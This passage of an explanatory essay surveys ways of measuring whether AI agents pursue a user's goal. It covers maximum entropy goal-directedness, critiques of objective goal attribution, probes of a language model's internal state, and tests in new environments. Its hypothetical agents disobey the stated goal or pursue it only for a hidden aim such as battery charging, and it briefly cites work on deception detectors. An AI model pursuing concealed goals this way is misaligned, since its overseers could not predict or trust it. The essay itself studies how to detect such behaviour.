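### Asking how well a goal predicts behaviour

Mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome is right for which goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MEG compares two predictions of what an agent will do, one based on the assumption that it is optimising a stated utility with some degree of competence, and the other on the assumption that it acts at random.

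For the goal "enter the goal room", the utility is 1 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere. For every possible success rate, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. In the four rooms, this policy enters the goal room with probability

q = e^β / (e^β + 3)

and each other room with probability (1 − q)/3. A large positive β describes an agent that nearly always enters the goal room, a β of zero describes one that chooses at random, and a large negative β describes one that nearly always avoids the goal room. MEG uses the β that best predicts the actual agent:

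MEG = max over β of E[ log₂( π_β(a|g) / (1/4) ) ]

Here π_β(a|g) is the probability that this policy gives to the room the agent actually enters, and 1/4 is the probability under random choice.

| Agent | Success | Outcome information | Best q | Calculation | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enters the goal room | 100% | 2 | 1 | log₂(1 / 0.25) | 2 |
| Enters the goal room with probability 0.7 | 70% | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.7 log₂(0.7 / 0.25) + 0.3 log₂(0.1 / 0.25) | 0.64 |
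| Always enters room 1 | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | log₂(0.25 / 0.25) | 0 |
| Always enters the room after the goal room | 0% | 2 | 0 | log₂((1/3) / 0.25) | 0.42 |

The next-room agent scores much lower on MEG than on mutual information. From the stated utility, one can predict that this agent will avoid the goal room, but not which of the other three rooms it will enter, so the best prediction gives its actual choice a probability of only 1/3.

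In this example, MEG equals the lower bound from Fano's inequality, because the best prediction uses only the agent's success rate and divides its failures evenly. Outcome information is therefore at least as high as MEG, and any excess is information about the goal that the stated utility doesn't explain. The excess is 1.58 bits for the next-room agent. It is 0.48 bits (1.12 bits of outcome information minus 0.64 bits of MEG) for the agent that is right 70% of the time and otherwise enters the next room along.

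The next-room agent scores above zero because always avoiding the goal room is unlikely to happen by accident. This becomes a serious problem with two rooms, because there is only one way to avoid the goal room, so "avoid the goal room" predicts a disobedient agent's choice perfectly. That agent gets 1 bit, the same as an agent that always obeys. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than random. The disobedient agent with two rooms would then score −1 and the next-room agent −0.42. They use the unsigned version for simplicity.

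MEG also depends on which utilities the experimenter considers. If the utility can be any function of the goal and the room, the next-room agent scores 2 bits, because "enter the room after the goal room" perfectly predicts its behaviour. The agent that always enters room 1 also scores 2 bits, because "be in room 1" perfectly predicts its behaviour, even though that behaviour carries no information about its goal input. So an agent can be strongly goal-directed and still ignore the goal its user specifies.

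In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, this choice mattered even for an agent following the best policy for its reward. They rewarded the agent for reaching any of four goal squares in a small grid world with a cliff. Its policy scored 18.9 nats for that reward, but 35.4 nats for the best utility their search found. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its movements better.

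MEG can't distinguish the agent that replays memorised routes, the one that follows door colours or the one that seeks to charge its battery from an agent that pursues the goal. In the familiar building, all three always enter the goal room, so they each score 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the conditions tested, and that a spurious goal may predict that behaviour just as well.

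They also prove a theorem that applies to the robot. If the robot's choices affect its charge only through whether it enters the goal room, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the room as towards the charge. The experimenter then has to change the arrangement to tell whether the robot wants the room for its own sake or as a means to charge.

### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model someone chose for it, and doesn't reveal a goal inside the system.

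One persuasive argument is that behaviour doesn't show how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs across a grid to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. All these goals predict the same run, and any test that distinguishes two of them leaves others that it doesn't distinguish.

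Some of their counterexamples are weaker. In one, a grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as any other behaviour. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random behaviour can't be told apart from optimal behaviour in these cases, as they say, but MEG doesn't count it as evidence of a goal. If every choice earns the same utility, the most random policy is the uniform one, and every agent scores 0 bits.

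Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. But the experiment tested only one method on raw weights, which leaves open whether a network's internal activity during a task would reveal more.

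*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if it wanted the room at 20°, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. The paper argues that an observer needs a further principle to decide which of these goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. It calls the observer's choices a reference frame. The agent that always enters room 1 is like the broken thermostat, since it has 2 bits of MEG for "be in room 1" and none for "enter the goal room".

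One reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be accurate within it. Once someone has specified the utility, the test conditions and the policies to compare, the agent that always enters room 1 scores zero for "enter the goal room", no matter who measures it. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent follows its user's goals also has a reason to choose that utility over the others. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which is close to what MEG does.

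Experiments can also settle some questions about how to describe a goal, even if not all of them. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported "move right".

Another reply is that these measures can be useful in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what goals to look for. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) takes the practical approach further by scoring an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions, including having a stable purpose and persisting with it over time. The total determines how much oversight the system might need, and the paper presents these levels as thresholds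 for governance, not as claims about what is in the system's mind.

In a third reply, for biology, Okasha argues that behaviour alone leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, but that goal-directedness could still be an objective property if the system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. This account may not cover everything that biologists call goal-directed.

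Arghal and colleagues looked for such inner states in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small network to read the grid from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The network placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even on 15 × 15 grids. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid the network read out. They interpret this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

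This match is suggestive, but some of the moves would have matched by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered activity in single layers at the positions from which they had read the grid, the model's choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered all the layers together, at other positions. The researchers therefore leave open whether the information they found causes the behaviour.

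### High information in new environments

A defender of mutual information could accept all these counterexamples and propose a stronger test: measure outcome information in many new environments, and also score success against the goal the user intended. If an agent did well on both, it would be much harder to explain its behaviour without saying that it pursues the goal.

Suppose an experimenter tests the agents in a long series of new buildings. Each building has four corridors leading to four rooms, as before, but the experimenter shuffles the room numbers and the door colours independently for every episode. Signs show which room is which.

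| Agent | Familiar building: bits | Familiar building: success | New buildings: bits | New buildings: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the signs and enters the goal room | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| Reads the signs and enters the next room | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Flashes its light, then enters room 1 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Replays a memorised route | 2 | 100% | 0 | 25% |
| Follows the door colour | 2 | 100% | 0 | 25% |
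| Enters the goal room to get charged | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |

Testing in new buildings identifies the agents that rely on memorised routes or door colours, and the success rate identifies the next-room agent. Outcome information also falls for the agents that rely on routes or colours, but so does their success rate, so measuring the information adds nothing about them. In general, reliable success guarantees high outcome information, so an experimenter who already knows the success rate learns little more about obedience by measuring the information. The evidence for pursuit comes mostly from testing in new environments and comparing the results with the intended goal.

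The agent that wants its battery charged passes every test in the table. It would fail if the experimenter sometimes charged the battery in advance, but adding this further condition requires guessing the agent's other goals.

An experimenter who can design environments freely could in principle work out an agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues note that this result relies on strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They add that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

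Knowing an agent's goal doesn't always make the agent predictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises a known utility and has learned exactly what each of its choices does in training. They prove that its behaviour in training only partly determines what it will do outside training, because different beliefs about how the world works can fit the same training data.

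Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Someone then wants to use it for patients taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit everything that happened in training. Under one, the first treatment works for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An AI that sincerely wants to cure patients would therefore choose differently depending on which model it had learned, and nothing in its past behaviour shows which one that is.

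Bellot and colleagues also give a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one of the agent's choices in a new situation. This condition is easier to meet if the circumstances that define the new situation were already common in training. Observers of language models have less information, because they don't know the goal either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so the same action can fit many combinations of the two.
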